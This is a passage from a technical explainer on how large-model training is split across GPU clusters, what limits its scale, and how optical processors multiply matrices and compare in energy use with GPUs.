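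Expert parallelism places the experts on different GPUs. In every expert layer, each token's data travels to the GPUs that hold its experts (in DeepSeek-V3, eight chosen for that token and one that all tokens use), and the results travel back. The backward pass repeats both trips. Any GPU may need to send data to any other, in amounts unknown until the router chooses each token's experts. If the router chooses a few experts more often than the others, the GPUs that hold them fall behind and the rest wait.

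To hide this traffic, DeepSeek's engineers divide the experts into small groups. While a GPU computes one group, it receives the tokens for the next and sends out the results of the previous one. This works only if the arithmetic takes at least as long as the communication. In the larger V4 model, each expert does 6,144 FLOP per byte sent or received, so each gigabyte per second of bandwidth can support about 6.1 teraFLOP/s of arithmetic. An H100 at its 16-bit peak would therefore need 161 gigabytes per second, which is more than the usual link between servers provides but less than NVLink provides. A processor ten times as fast would need 1,610 gigabytes per second.

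### Matching the layout to the network

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph argue for combining these methods because the traffic from each one grows with the number of parts it creates, whereas the number of GPUs is the product of those numbers. Three methods that each split the work 16 ways can therefore use 4,096 GPUs. Falcon-180B's training also used 4,096 GPUs, with eight-way tensor parallelism, eight pipeline stages and 64 copies of that arrangement.

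How training is divided depends on how the GPUs are wired together, as in Meta's cluster for Llama 4. The cluster has more than 100,000 GPUs in several buildings, each of which contains several zones of many racks. Compared with a message within a rack, a message takes 7 times as long to reach another rack in the same zone, 15 times as long to reach another zone, and 30 times as long to reach another building. Bandwidth also falls with distance. The links between zones can carry only 1/2.8 of what the GPUs could send at full speed, up from 1/7 in the network for Llama 3.

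Si and colleagues keep tensor parallelism on the fastest links because the calculation has to wait for its exchanges. Expert and pipeline parallelism use the next-fastest links. Data parallelism, sharded or not, covers the longest distances. It moves a lot of data, but the GPUs can transfer most of it while they compute. The program that assigns work to GPUs takes the wiring into account and puts the tasks that exchange the most data on GPUs that are close together.

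The choice of all-reduce algorithm also depends on distance. A ring of 4,096 GPUs would wait for the network 4,095 times in each half of the operation. Meta's engineers generally use methods in which each GPU exchanges data with a different partner at every step, so 12 steps are enough. They kept the ring for exchanges between buildings, where its steady traffic between neighbors is less likely to overload the links. Their software made Llama 4 training steps up to 12% faster than NVIDIA's standard library did.

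Large clusters lose surprisingly little speed to all this communication. Training Llama 3.1 on up to 16,000 H100s achieved 38 to 43% utilization, not far below what Baidu's program reached on 16 GPUs.

### Failures

In plain synchronous training, one broken GPU stops the whole job. *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) notes that Meta reported hundreds of unexpected interruptions, most of them caused by hardware, while training Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs. After each interruption, engineers have to restart from the last saved copy of the model and repeat any work done since.

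Meta's job stopped hundreds of times in 54 days. If "hundreds" means at least 200, that is about four times a day or more. If failures rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, a job on 100,000 would stop roughly once an hour. Si and colleagues found that 96,000 GPUs needed over four minutes to set up their connections with NVIDIA's library. Repeating that setup after hourly failures would take more than an hour and a half a day. Meta's version does the setup up to 11 times as fast.

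Meta also changed the layout so that a failure affects fewer GPUs. It divided the cluster into groups of about 4,000 GPUs, each with a complete copy of the model split across its GPUs, and the groups share gradients only at the end of each step. When a machine fails, its group drops out and the others continue with a slightly smaller batch. The group rejoins once engineers have replaced the machine. In a cluster of 100,000 GPUs, losing one group temporarily removes about 4% of the computing power, whereas the older method would stop the whole run.

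A chip can also produce a wrong number without reporting an error, a fault called silent data corruption. *LLM-PRISM* (2026) cites six interruptions that Meta attributed to it during those 54 days, and Google's estimate that it happened every week or two while training its Gemini models. To make errors easier to trace, DeepSeek's engineers made V4's training deterministic, so that repeating a calculation gives exactly the same bits. Baidu's team had valued repeatable runs for the same reason.

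### The critical batch size

A larger batch would give more GPUs enough work, but as Baidu's speech team had found, the returns diminish, because extra examples only reduce the random error in the gradient. While that error is large, doubling the batch allows nearly twice as much progress per step. Once it is small, more examples add little. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph use a formula that McCandlish and colleagues proposed in 2018:

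progress per step = (maximum progress) / (1 + B₀/B),

where B is the batch size and B₀ the critical batch size. At B = B₀, a step makes half the maximum progress. Doubling the batch raises this to two thirds, so the extra GPUs do twice the work for a third more progress. At nine times B₀, a step makes 90% of the maximum progress, and almost all further computation is wasted.

The critical batch size rises as a model improves, since smaller errors take more examples to detect. Estimates of how fast it rises differ, which matters a great deal for very large runs. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph derive that it grows with the sixth root of training compute, so a thousandfold increase in compute would allow a batch about three times as large. In a 2024 paper, DeepSeek found that it grows at close to the cube root, which would allow a batch ten times as large. But many of DeepSeek's models were small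 for the amount of data they trained on, so the result may not apply to models with the usual ratio of size to data.

### The limits that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph calculated

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, and David Schneider-Joseph asked how large a training run could get before moving data took too much of the time. Testing this would have required millions of GPUs, so they built a mathematical model of a cluster that searches all the ways of combining the parallel methods and picks the fastest. They assumed that a run lasts three months and that developers use about 20 training tokens per parameter, a ratio DeepMind researchers had found makes the best use of compute. In their simpler calculations, they also fixed the batch at 4 million tokens and the depth at 100 blocks, because they expected the two to grow at similar rates.

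On H100 servers with ordinary links, utilization would fall below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain once a training run exceeded about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP. The largest run known at the time of this estimate used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

A larger run is possible beyond this point, at a higher cost per FLOP. Latency sets a harder limit, which Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* derives in a few lines for a model with 120 blocks. Each training step involves at least 480 matrix multiplications that have to happen one after another (two per block in each direction). Each takes at least 9 microseconds, counting the time to start the calculation and to exchange the result, so a step takes at least 4.3 milliseconds. Three months have room for 1.8 billion such steps. At 4 million tokens per step, this comes to 7.2 × 10¹⁵ tokens, enough for a model with 360 trillion parameters.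 In general,

N ≤ (training time × batch size) / (80 × number of blocks × latency).

Such a run takes 6 × N × 20N FLOP, or about 2 × 10³¹. No number of extra GPUs would make a larger run possible in three months. Latency is not a problem for current models because their individual multiplications take a millisecond or more.

These thresholds are sensitive to the assumptions. Both rise with the square of the ratio of batch size to depth, so tripling the ratio would raise them ninefold. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph consider their estimates accurate only within one or two orders of magnitude, and if batch size grows at DeepSeek's faster rate, the first threshold rises from 2 × 10²⁸ to 3 × 10³³ FLOP. Other assumptions are optimistic. In their model, no GPU fails and each token goes to a single expert, whereas DeepSeek-V3 sends each token to nine. Cost could also end the growth sooner. At the 2024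 rental price of $3.50 an hour for an H100, a run of 10³⁰ FLOP would cost over a trillion dollars.

They also calculated how far better hardware would raise the first threshold:

| Hardware | Largest efficient three-month run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| H100 servers with ordinary links | 2 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays cut to a tenth | 1 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink speed between all GPUs | 4 × 10²⁹ |
| NVLink speed and delays cut to a tenth | 5 × 10³¹ |
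| Unlimited network bandwidth and delays cut to a tenth | 9 × 10³¹ |

Faster arithmetic is missing from the table because it would lower the threshold. The older A100 has a threshold of 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP, slightly above the H100's, because arithmetic speed increased more than bandwidth from the A100 to the H100. According to the formulas behind these thresholds, a chip with ten times the H100's arithmetic speed but the same network and memory bandwidth would stay busy only if each piece of a weight matrix had ten times as many rows and columns and each slice of the batch had ten times as many tokens. A given training job could then occupy only a thousandth as many chips at good utilization. The new chip could still match the H100 by running at a tenth of its full speed, but on a large cluster most of the added speed would be wasted.

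### What has changed since 2024

The uncertainty about batch size has narrowed a little. A few days before Epoch AI published its article, Zhang and colleagues reported that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the number of training tokens. For 15 trillion tokens, their formula gives about 28 million tokens per batch, seven times the figure that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used. When Epoch AI put this result into the model, the first threshold rose to about 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) reports a boundary beyond which more GPUs no longer lowered the loss, even with the best batch size for each combination of GPU count and deadline. But the models trained repeatedly on only a billion tokens, so the boundary may reflect the shortage of data as much as the batch size.

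Hardware has moved part of the way toward the table's third row. NVIDIA's GB200 NVL72 connects 72 GPUs at 900 gigabytes per second each, while an H100 server connects eight at about half that speed. Zhao and colleagues calculate that, for a chatbot writing text, the NVL72 would cut the time for one exchange between experts from 121 to 7 microseconds. They had not tested this, and their calculation is for running a model, but training involves the same kind of exchange. Epoch AI noted in 2024 that latency had improved more slowly since 2017 than any other relevant hardware measure, and Meta's longer connections between buildings add to latency.

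Clusters have also grown toward the threshold. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing hardware, followed by Colossus 2 with 946. The city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. According to Epoch AI, the largest site had computing power equivalent to 100,000 H100s in September 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025.

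If an H100 and its share of the server draw 1.3 kilowatts, 1,037 megawatts would run about 800,000 of them. At 400 teraFLOP/s each, they would do 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in three months, an eighth of the original threshold. Newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so the figure for such a site could be several times higher, but one training run doesn't necessarily use the whole site. The predicted drop in utilization is therefore probably still untested, but a cluster a few times larger could test it.

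## How light can multiply matrices

Computing with light looks attractive because nearly all the arithmetic in training consists of matrix products. When light passes through a fixed arrangement of lenses, mirrors or silicon channels, each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, and a matrix product consists of such sums. Optical processors use this to do part of a calculation. Their designs differ mainly in how they represent the weights and how quickly they can change them.

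### Putting numbers on light

The simplest way to encode a number in a beam of light is to set its brightness. A modulator lets through an adjustable share of a laser beam, so 0.7 becomes a beam at 70% of full power. Brightness can't be negative, so many designs use the light's electric field instead, which rises and falls as a wave. The wave's height gives the size of the number, and its phase (where its peaks fall compared with those of a reference wave) gives the sign. For a negative number, the peaks line up with the reference wave's troughs. Designs mostly use wavelength to keep numbers separate. Beams of slightly different infrared wavelengths can share one waveguide, a narrow channel that guides light across a chip, and each can have its own brightness.

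At the other end, a photodetector produces a current proportional to the light's power. Power is proportional to the square of the field, so fields of 3 and −3 give the same reading, and recovering the sign requires a reference beam or a second detector. A digital-to-analog converter (DAC) supplies the modulator's signal, and an analog-to-digital converter (ADC) turns the detector's current into a digital number.

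Adding numbers with light is easy. If beams of brightness 0.3 and 0.5 with different wavelengths fall on one detector, the reading is 0.8. When waves have the same wavelength, their fields add, so fields of 3 and −2 make 1. Multiplying by a fixed number is also easy, because a filter that passes 40% of the light multiplies its brightness by 0.4.

A general-purpose computer also has to store, copy and switch signals, which is much harder with light. A beam crosses a one-centimeter chip in about 80 trillionths of a second, so any result needed later has to go into electronic memory. A splitter can send a beam to many places at once, but each of four copies has a quarter of the power, whereas a transistor puts out a signal at full strength. Switching requires one beam to control another, but beams normally pass through each other. *An optical transistor of the nonlinear resonant structure* (2026)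 calls a practical optical transistor "still elusive". To be useful in logic, such a device would have to put out at least twice the power it takes in, so that it could feed two more like it. *Analog Photonics Computing for Information Processing, Inference and Optimisation* (2023) also lists size and energy use as persistent problems.

Most researchers have therefore given up on optical logic and instead build analog devices for tasks that tolerate some error. McMahon (2023) writes in *The physics of optical computing* that any analog computer can hardly exceed 10 bits of effective precision.

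### Why the speed of light is not the reason

The speed of light would do little to make optical computers faster, because optical signals would cross a chip at most about twice as fast as electrical ones. McMahon notes that, relative to the speed of light in a vacuum, light travels at about 0.4 times that speed in a silicon waveguide, while electrical signals travel at about 0.2 times that speed in the wires of a chip and 0.43 times on a circuit board.

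Light's potential advantages lie in how delay grows with distance and how many signals can travel side by side. Delay in a thin wire grows with the square of its length unless engineers add amplifiers along the way, and connecting more receivers slows the signal further. Delay in an optical waveguide grows only in proportion to its length. Light also has room for far more signals because its usable frequency range is about 500 terahertz, compared with about 5 gigahertz for electronic processors. Electronics still has to produce and read each signal, typically at a few gigahertz, so designers use this range mostly by sending many wavelengths at once.

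An optical matrix does many multiplications for each signal the electronics handles. With 64 inputs and 64 outputs, it does 4,096 multiplications each time light passes through, while the electronics handles only 64 numbers on each side. But optical components are large. About a million fit on a square centimeter, compared with 10 billion transistors. At its 16-bit peak, an H100 does 4.9 × 10¹⁴ multiply-accumulates per second (each is one multiplication added to a running sum, or two FLOP). A single 64 × 64 optical matrix would need 120 billion new input vectors per second to match that, so a competitive chip would have to use larger matrices, many wavelengths or many copies of the circuit.

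### Meshes of interferometers

A Mach-Zehnder interferometer (MZI) splits light in two, delays one part and recombines them, so that the delay sets how much light leaves by each of two exits. Clements, Humphreys and colleagues (2016), in *An Optimal Design for Universal Multiport Interferometers*, describe its effect on two incoming fields with this matrix:

```
T(θ, φ) = | e^(iφ) cos θ    −sin θ |
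          | e^(iφ) sin θ     cos θ |
```

The delay inside the MZI determines θ, and a second delay at one input determines φ. The factor e^(iφ) is 1 when φ is zero and −1 when that delay is half a wavelength. With φ = 0 and θ = 36.9°, cos θ is 0.8 and sin θ is 0.6. Incoming fields of 1 and 2 then leave as

0.8 × 1 − 0.6 × 2 = −0.4 and 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2.

The total power is 1² + 2² = 5 before the MZI and 0.4² + 2.2² = 5 after it, so the MZI has only redistributed the light. Matrices that preserve total power are called unitary, and a mesh of N(N − 1)/2 MZIs can produce any N × N unitary matrix.

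Weight matrices in a neural network are almost never unitary, but singular value decomposition factors any matrix M into UΣV†, where U and V† are unitary and Σ scales each channel by its own factor. The light can therefore pass through one mesh for V†, a row of attenuators for Σ and a second mesh for U. For the matrix with rows (0.82, 0.24) and (0.24, 0.68), the light passes through a 36.9° MZI that rotates in the opposite direction to the one in the example above, then an attenuator that halves the lower field, and then the MZI from that example.

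| Position | Upper field | Lower field |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 2 |
| After the first MZI | 2 | 1 |
| After the attenuator | 2 | 0.5 |
| After the second MZI | 1.3 | 1.6 |

Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer: 0.82 × 1 + 0.24 × 2 = 1.3 and 0.24 × 1 + 0.68 × 2 = 1.6. Attenuators can't multiply by more than 1 (Hadia, Tsilipakos and colleagues, 2026, *Metadevices that compute*), so engineers scale the matrix down first and correct the result afterward. The two meshes and the attenuators add up to N(N − 1) + N = N² adjustable devices, one for each weight.

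Current work on optical neural networks started with this design, although researchers had multiplied matrices with light since the 1970s. In *Deep Learning with Coherent Nanophotonic Circuits* (2016, journal version 2017), Shen, Harris and colleagues ran a small network on a silicon chip with 56 MZIs. The network had two layers of four neurons and had to tell four spoken vowels apart. They trained it on an ordinary computer and then set the MZIs to the resulting weights. The chip identified 138 of 180 test recordings correctly (76.7%), compared with 165 (91.7%) in simulation. The main errors came from detector noise and from imprecise phases, caused partly by heat leaking between neighboring phase shifters. According to IEEE Spectrum, two startups based at MIT, Lightmatter and Lightelligence, went on to develop accelerators that use interferometers.

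In larger meshes, light passes through more MZIs, so more of it is lost and small manufacturing errors add up. In the layout by Clements and colleagues, light crosses at most N MZIs per mesh, compared with 2N − 3 in the older standard design. In *A Case Study on the Performance Metrics of Integrated Photonic Computing* (2025), Brückerhoff-Plückelmann, Dijkstra and colleagues assume that a heater-tuned MZI loses 0.23 decibels, or about 5% of the light. A 64 × 64 matrix takes two meshes, or about 128 MZIs in a row, so roughly 0.1% of the light would be left. For a 128 × 128 matrix, about a millionth would be left. They calculate that a different version, with a single mesh and a separate wavelength for each input, could exceed 100 × 100 if the components are good enough. The largest mesh they cite is Lightmatter's, at 64 × 64.

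Area and heat set further limits. At 2,000 square micrometers per heater, the 67 million weights of an 8,192 × 8,192 matrix would cover 0.13 square meters, so a chip has to process such a matrix in pieces and load new weights for each piece. At 25 milliwatts per heater, holding even 4,096 weights takes about 100 watts.

Loading new weights is slow. *Harnessing Photonics for Machine Intelligence* (Zhu, Ning and colleagues, 2026) puts the time needed to reset the phase shifters at 10 nanoseconds to 10 microseconds. At 5 billion vectors per second, 8,192 tokens pass through a 64 × 64 piece in 1.6 microseconds, so with the slowest devices the mesh would be idle 86% of the time. Calculating the settings can take far longer, with *Lightening-Transformer* (Zhu, Gu and colleagues, 2023) giving 1.5 milliseconds on a CPU for a 12 × 12 matrix. A finished model needs this calculation only once, but training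 repeats it at every step because the weights change.

### Banks of microrings

A microring is a loop of waveguide a few micrometers across, next to a straight waveguide. Light enters the ring strongly only if a whole number of wavelengths fits around it. In a microring weight bank, each input has its own wavelength and each weight has its own ring. Slightly warming a ring changes which wavelength fits, which changes how much of its input's light goes to a "plus" detector and how much to a "minus" detector.

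Suppose one ring sends 80% of its light to the plus side and 20% to the minus side, so its weight is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A second ring sends 30% to the plus side and 70% to the minus side, so its weight is −0.4. With inputs of 0.5 and 1, the plus detector reads 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.7 and the minus detector reads 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.8. The difference, −0.1, is the weighted sum. Each detector adds up all the wavelengths without separating them. *Principles of Neuromorphic Photonics* (2018) identifies this as the difference from ordinary fiber networks, where a receiver picks out a single wavelength.

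Each weight depends on one ring, so there is no need to calculate a decomposition. *Nonlinear dynamics in neuromorphic photonic networks* (2024) simulates a bank of five rings and derives a single heater current for every weight from −1 to +1, but the procedure leaves out many of the physical effects that limit precision in experiments, including temperature. Heat sets the weights, so any stray heat changes them.

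The banks built so far are small. *Neuromorphic Silicon Photonic Networks* (2016) describes a network of four neurons with 16 rings, and *Photonic neural networks based on integrated silicon microresonators* (2023) shows a 4 × 4 bank that multiplies a matrix by a vector. The number of inputs is hard to increase because each ring also responds to other wavelengths at regular intervals, typically about 1 terahertz apart in frequency, and all the inputs have to fit into one such interval. By Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues' rule, each input needs a frequency band about ten times as wide as the rate at which its value changes. A bank therefore has room for about 100 inputs at a billion values per second, but only about 10 at 10 billion.

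### Crossbars that modulate both operands

Meshes and ring banks send the inputs through as light and build the weights into the hardware. A third kind of processor sends both as light. It relies on a beam splitter, which combines fields x and y into two outputs, (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2. Two detectors measure their powers, and subtracting one reading from the other gives

(x + y)²/2 − (x − y)²/2 = 2xy.

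For x = 3 and y = 2, the readings are 12.5 and 0.5, and the difference is 12. If y is −2, the readings swap places and the difference is −12, so negative numbers need no special treatment.

In *Large-Scale Optical Neural Networks based on Photoelectric Multiplication* (2018), Hamerly, Bernstein and colleagues proposed sending the inputs and weights as two streams of pulses. Each pair of pulses adds a little charge to a capacitor, and the total charge after the last pair represents the weighted sum. In a crossbar, one set of streams runs along the rows of a grid and the other along the columns, with a multiplier at each crossing. An 8 × 8 grid computes 64 sums at once, and each pulse takes part in eight multiplications. The 2023 design by Zhu and colleagues also uses several wavelengths, so each detector pair adds up several products per pulse.

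Here the weights can change as fast as the modulators can switch. The 2026 review by Zhu and colleagues cites a chip that updates its weights at over 40 gigahertz. The chip is made of lithium niobate, a crystal whose optical properties respond quickly to voltage. But the electronics has to resend every weight each time the grid uses it, so the converters have to convert much more data.

A larger grid also divides the light further, since each crossing in an N × N grid receives only 1/N of each beam. In an older kind of crossbar, which uses adjustable absorbers for weights, even less light gets through. Only 1/N² of one input's light reaches any one output, or 1/4,096 for a 64 × 64 matrix. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues cite a 9 × 3 example. Crossbars that combine fields also depend on a stable phase. If heat shifts one beam by 26 degrees relative to the other, every product comes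 out 10% too small. The 2018 and 2023 designs are proposals that their developers tested in simulation, so their claims about large grids remain predictions.

### Lenses and pixel arrays

Light can also multiply matrices outside a chip. *An optical neural network using less than 1 photon per multiplication* (2021) describes a setup in which each pixel of a display shows one input as brightness. Its light falls on a matching pixel of a spatial light modulator, a panel like a small transparent screen, where the share of light that gets through represents the weight. A lens then focuses all the light for one row of the matrix onto a detector, which adds it up. The setup needs a copy of the inputs for each row and works only with non-negative numbers.

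These are by far the largest optical matrices. McMahon cites two experiments with about 500,000 multiplications per pass, enough for a 700 × 700 matrix, and modulators with up to 10 million pixels are on sale. But the weights change very slowly. Liquid-crystal pixels take around a millisecond to switch, so a panel of 500,000 pixels can load about 500 million weights per second, while an H100 can read 1.7 trillion 16-bit weights per second from its memory. McMahon estimates that fixed patterns etched into a surface could hold over a billion weights on 100 square centimeters, but nobody could change them afterward. Free-space systems are also harder to mass-produce than chips.

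A lens can compute the two-dimensional Fourier transform of an image without any weights. The image enters as a pattern of light, and its transform appears one focal length behind the lens. The transform shows how much of each pattern of stripes, from broad to fine, the image contains. Applying the same filter at every position of an image (a convolution) is equivalent to multiplying each component of the transform by a number. To do this with light, one lens produces the transform, a mask multiplies it point by point, and a second lens turns the result back into an image. For an image of 1,000 × 1,000 pixels and a filter of 100 × 100, this replaces 10 billion multiplications with one pass of light. Engineers processed radar data this way in the 1960s. The method would suit the convolutional layers of Baidu's image networks, but the large matrices in language models have a different weight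 for each pair of input and output, so a convolution can't replace them.

### Nonlinear functions

Without the nonlinear function between them, two successive layers would be equivalent to a single matrix, so adding layers wouldn't let the network compute anything that one layer couldn't. Ordinary optics can't supply this function, because doubling the light that enters a lens or a mesh doubles the light that leaves.

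Some materials, called saturable absorbers, block weak light but let strong light through. Shen and colleagues proposed placing one after each layer and estimated that this would take about 1 milliwatt per neuron. In their experiment, they measured the light, calculated the absorber's effect electronically and fed the result into the next stage. Most designs do something similar, since the detectors already produce an electrical signal and a digital circuit can compute any function from it. The electronics also has to handle layer normalization and save the activations for the backward pass. Light therefore does the matrix products, but the data has to be converted to electrical signals and back at every layer.

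### The problem of attention

When a layer multiplies tokens by trained weights, the weight matrix stays the same for every token in the batch. Attention also multiplies queries by keys, and the network must first compute both of those matrices from the text.

A mesh handles this badly because the decomposition is slow. Even if all 8,192 queries in a long text share the same keys, a mesh running at 5 billion queries per second finishes them in 1.6 microseconds, while the decomposition for just a 12 × 12 piece takes almost a thousand times as long. Liquid-crystal panels are also too slow. Microring banks avoid the decomposition, but their heaters limit how fast they can switch to new keys. They also encode their inputs as brightness, so they have to process the positive and negative parts separately. Crossbars that modulate both operands have neither problem, which is why Zhu and colleagues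 built their 2023 design around one. Lightmatter's later 128 × 128 processor instead broadcasts the inputs as light and applies the weights electronically.

Zhu and colleagues' 2026 simulations leave meshes out of the attention test. That test used only four queries at a time, which gives a processor little chance to reuse the keys it has loaded, so it probably makes weights that are slow to change look like a bigger problem than they would be in training on long texts. But training has a similar difficulty outside attention, because the product that gives the gradient for a layer's weights, about a third of the arithmetic, also combines two matrices that are new in every batch.

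## Whether an optical processor saves energy once every part is counted

Light can multiply numbers using almost no energy, but most optical designs convert data from digital form to light and back at each layer, and those conversions use a lot of energy. An optical processor therefore saves energy only if it does enough multiplications per conversion.

### Spreading the cost of conversion

Multiplying a vector by an N × N matrix takes N² multiply-accumulates (MACs). If the weights are already in place, the electronics only has to write N inputs and read N outputs. With an energy of E_in per input and E_out per output,

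energy per MAC = N × (E_in + E_out) / N² = (E_in + E_out) / N.

If each conversion takes 10 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), the conversions use 2 picojoules per multiply-accumulate operation (MAC) for a 10 × 10 matrix and 0.02 picojoules for a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix. A GPU gains much less from a larger matrix, because its circuits switch for every multiplication.

Hamerly and colleagues derived a similar formula for their design, which sends both matrices as light. For an m × k matrix multiplied by a k × n matrix,

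energy per MAC = (1/m + 1/n) × E_in + E_out / k.

All three dimensions have to be large here. If each is 100 and each conversion uses 1 picojoule, conversion uses 0.03 picojoules per multiply-accumulate operation (MAC). Hamerly and colleagues compared their design with GPUs at about 20 picojoules per MAC and specialized digital chips at about 1.

### How little light a multiplication needs

Light arrives in separate photons, and the number that reaches a detector varies at random. If the average is n, the typical variation is √n, so the error is about 10% with 100 photons and 1% with 10,000. This variation is called shot noise, and with ordinary laser light, better equipment cannot remove it.

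The error depends on the total number of photons that reach the detector, however many multiplications they represent. If an output needs 10,000 photons, a sum of 100 products needs 100 photons per MAC, and a sum of 10,000 products needs one. Hamerly and colleagues simulated networks that recognize handwritten digits. With 100 neurons in each inner layer, the networks needed 5 to 10 photons per MAC to come close to their noise-free accuracy. With 1,000 neurons, they needed 0.5 to 1 photon per MAC, which is less than a millionth of a picojoule. AlexNet, a larger network for recognizing photographs, needed about 20. *An optical neural network using less than 1 photon per multiplication* shows experimentally that such low levels are possible.

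The shot-noise limit on an optical processor's energy use is below the minimum that physics sets for ordinary digital logic, whose operations are irreversible. Hamerly and colleagues put that minimum at 3 millionths of a picojoule for a 32-bit multiplication. But today's GPUs use more than 100,000 times that much, and an optical processor's converters use far more energy than its light. The shot-noise limit is therefore mostly evidence that light has a lot of room for improvement.

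### Why the advantage could grow with model size

Language models have become wider, so their sums have more terms. Anderson, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Optical Transformers*, tested whether optics could benefit from this. They ran about 10,000 sums from a small transformer on a laboratory setup with a phone display, a liquid-crystal panel and a camera, then used the measured errors to simulate complete models.

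In separate simulations with only shot noise, models between 192 and 1,536 numbers wide performed as well as 8-bit digital versions if they had enough light. The narrowest model needed 1,500 photons per MAC to do this. The number of photons per sum stayed roughly constant as the models got wider, so the number per MAC fell roughly in inverse proportion to the width.

Anderson and colleagues also estimated the energy use of a hypothetical accelerator that holds all the weights in place and processes 10 billion vectors per second. It would use about 140 times less energy than an NVIDIA A100 for a model with 530 billion parameters, and about 8,500 times less for an imagined model with 4 quadrillion parameters. For small models, it would save almost no energy.

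These estimates apply to running a trained model on an optical array as wide as the model. A smaller array must process each weight matrix in pieces, and the electronics must convert the inputs again for each piece. The N in the first formula is therefore the width of the array, even if the model is much wider. Anderson and colleagues calculate that a 100-fold advantage requires a 10,000 × 10,000 array that finishes a matrix-vector multiplication every tenth of a nanosecond. One such array would do as many MACs per second as about 2,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak. They say that building a system that is at once fast, large and efficient remains an open challenge.

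### Precision, lost light and weights

Zhu and colleagues' 2026 review models the power of a converter as

P = F × 2^b × f,

where b is the number of bits, f the number of samples per second and F a constant that measures the converter's quality. Each extra bit doubles the power. An ADC with an F of 24.8 femtojoules (thousandths of a picojoule), the value Anderson and colleagues use, needs 3.2 picojoules for a 7-bit sample, 25 for a 10-bit sample and about 1,600 for a 16-bit sample.

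The review's formula for laser power is

P_laser = 10^((S + L)/10) × 2^b / η × 1/(1 − 10^(−R/10)).

S is the required margin over noise and L is the loss of light on the way to the detector, both in decibels. η is the share of its electricity that the laser turns into light, and R measures the contrast between a modulator's brightest and darkest settings. Every 10 decibels of loss multiplies the required power by ten, so a 64 × 64 mesh that lets through 0.1% of the light needs a laser 1,000 times as powerful as a lossless mesh does. In the formula, the required power doubles with each extra bit, which makes sense if most of the noise comes from the electronics. If shot noise dominates, each extra bit takes four times as much light.

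Losses can even reverse the benefit of a larger array. Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues find that total laser power in a crossbar with absorbers grows as N^2.5. Doubling N then multiplies laser power by 5.7 but the number of MACs by only four.

Higher-resolution converters don't guarantee more accurate results. In *LightMat-HP*, Gong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) multiplied pairs of whole numbers by sending light through two modulators in a row. Their converters had 12 and 14 bits, but the average error was 7.8% for 3-bit numbers and 16% for 7-bit numbers. Noise and distortion in the analog parts limited the accuracy, so converters with more bits would not have reduced the error.

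The energy per MAC used to hold the weights doesn't fall as N grows. Each weight does one MAC per vector, so a 2-milliwatt heater in an array that processes 10 billion vectors per second adds 0.2 picojoules to every MAC. A 25-milliwatt heater, the value Brückerhoff-Plückelmann and colleagues assume for interferometers, adds 2.5 picojoules. In Gong and colleagues' prototype, each modulator has a controller that monitors the light and corrects the voltage as the device drifts. If every weight needed its own controller, the calibration energy per MAC wouldn't fall as N grows either.

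### A worked example

NVIDIA rates the H100 at 700 watts. At its 16-bit peak of 494.5 trillion MACs per second, it uses 1.4 picojoules per MAC. Its 8-bit peak is twice as high, so each MAC takes 0.71 picojoules (710 femtojoules). The newer B200 is rated at 1,000 watts and peaks at 2,250 trillion 8-bit MACs per second, or about 440 femtojoules per MAC. Hadia and colleagues also divide peak speed by rated power when they compare GPUs with optical devices, and they warn that the result is not a measured efficiency. A GPU in real use does fewer MACs per joule.

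The table estimates the same quantity for an optical array that holds its weights in place. All the energies in the second column are assumptions.

| Part | Assumed energy | MACs that share it | N = 64 | N = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading and converting an input (5 bits) | 12.4 pJ | N | 194 fJ | 12.1 fJ |
| Amplifying, converting and storing an output (7 bits) | 8.0 pJ | N | 125 fJ | 7.8 fJ |
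| Laser light for an output | 4.6 pJ | N | 72 fJ | 4.5 fJ |
| Loading a weight (8 bits) | 88 pJ | 8,192 | 11 fJ | 10.7 fJ |
| **Total per MAC** | | | **about 400 fJ** | **about 35 fJ** |
| Total with a 2-milliwatt heater per weight | 0.2 pJ more | 1 | about 600 fJ | about 235 fJ |

The memory, amplifier and converter energies come from Anderson and colleagues, who based them on existing components. The table's laser figure is the energy of the 288,000 photons per sum that their narrowest model needed, multiplied by 100 on the assumption that 10% of the light reaches the detector and the laser is 10% efficient. The weight's 88 picojoules include 8 to read it from off-chip memory and 80 for an 8-bit conversion, scaled up from the 5-bit converter. The array processes 10 billion vectors per second, and each weight is used for 8,192 tokens before it changes.

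At N = 64, the optical array uses about as much energy per MAC as the B200, and more if heaters hold the weights. At N = 1,024, it uses about a thirteenth as much as the B200 without heaters and about half as much with them. These results are very sensitive to precision. With 8-bit inputs and outputs, the energy without heaters rises to about 1,600 femtojoules per MAC at N = 64 and 110 at N = 1,024, so the smaller array would use more than three times as much as the B200.

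The larger array is also much harder to build. A million heaters at 2 milliwatts each would draw about 2 kilowatts. Liquid-crystal pixels need only about 0.2 microwatts each, but they switch slowly. The array would process 8,192 vectors in 0.8 microseconds, then wait about a millisecond for new weights.

A crossbar that sends both matrices as light avoids this problem. With the same assumed input energy and 5 bits for both matrices, it would use about 390 femtojoules per MAC at N = 64 and 25 at N = 1,024, plus the laser's energy. This makes it the more promising design for training. These totals exclude calibration, the nonlinear functions and the digital circuits that add up partial results when a matrix is larger than the array.

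### A simulation of complete processors

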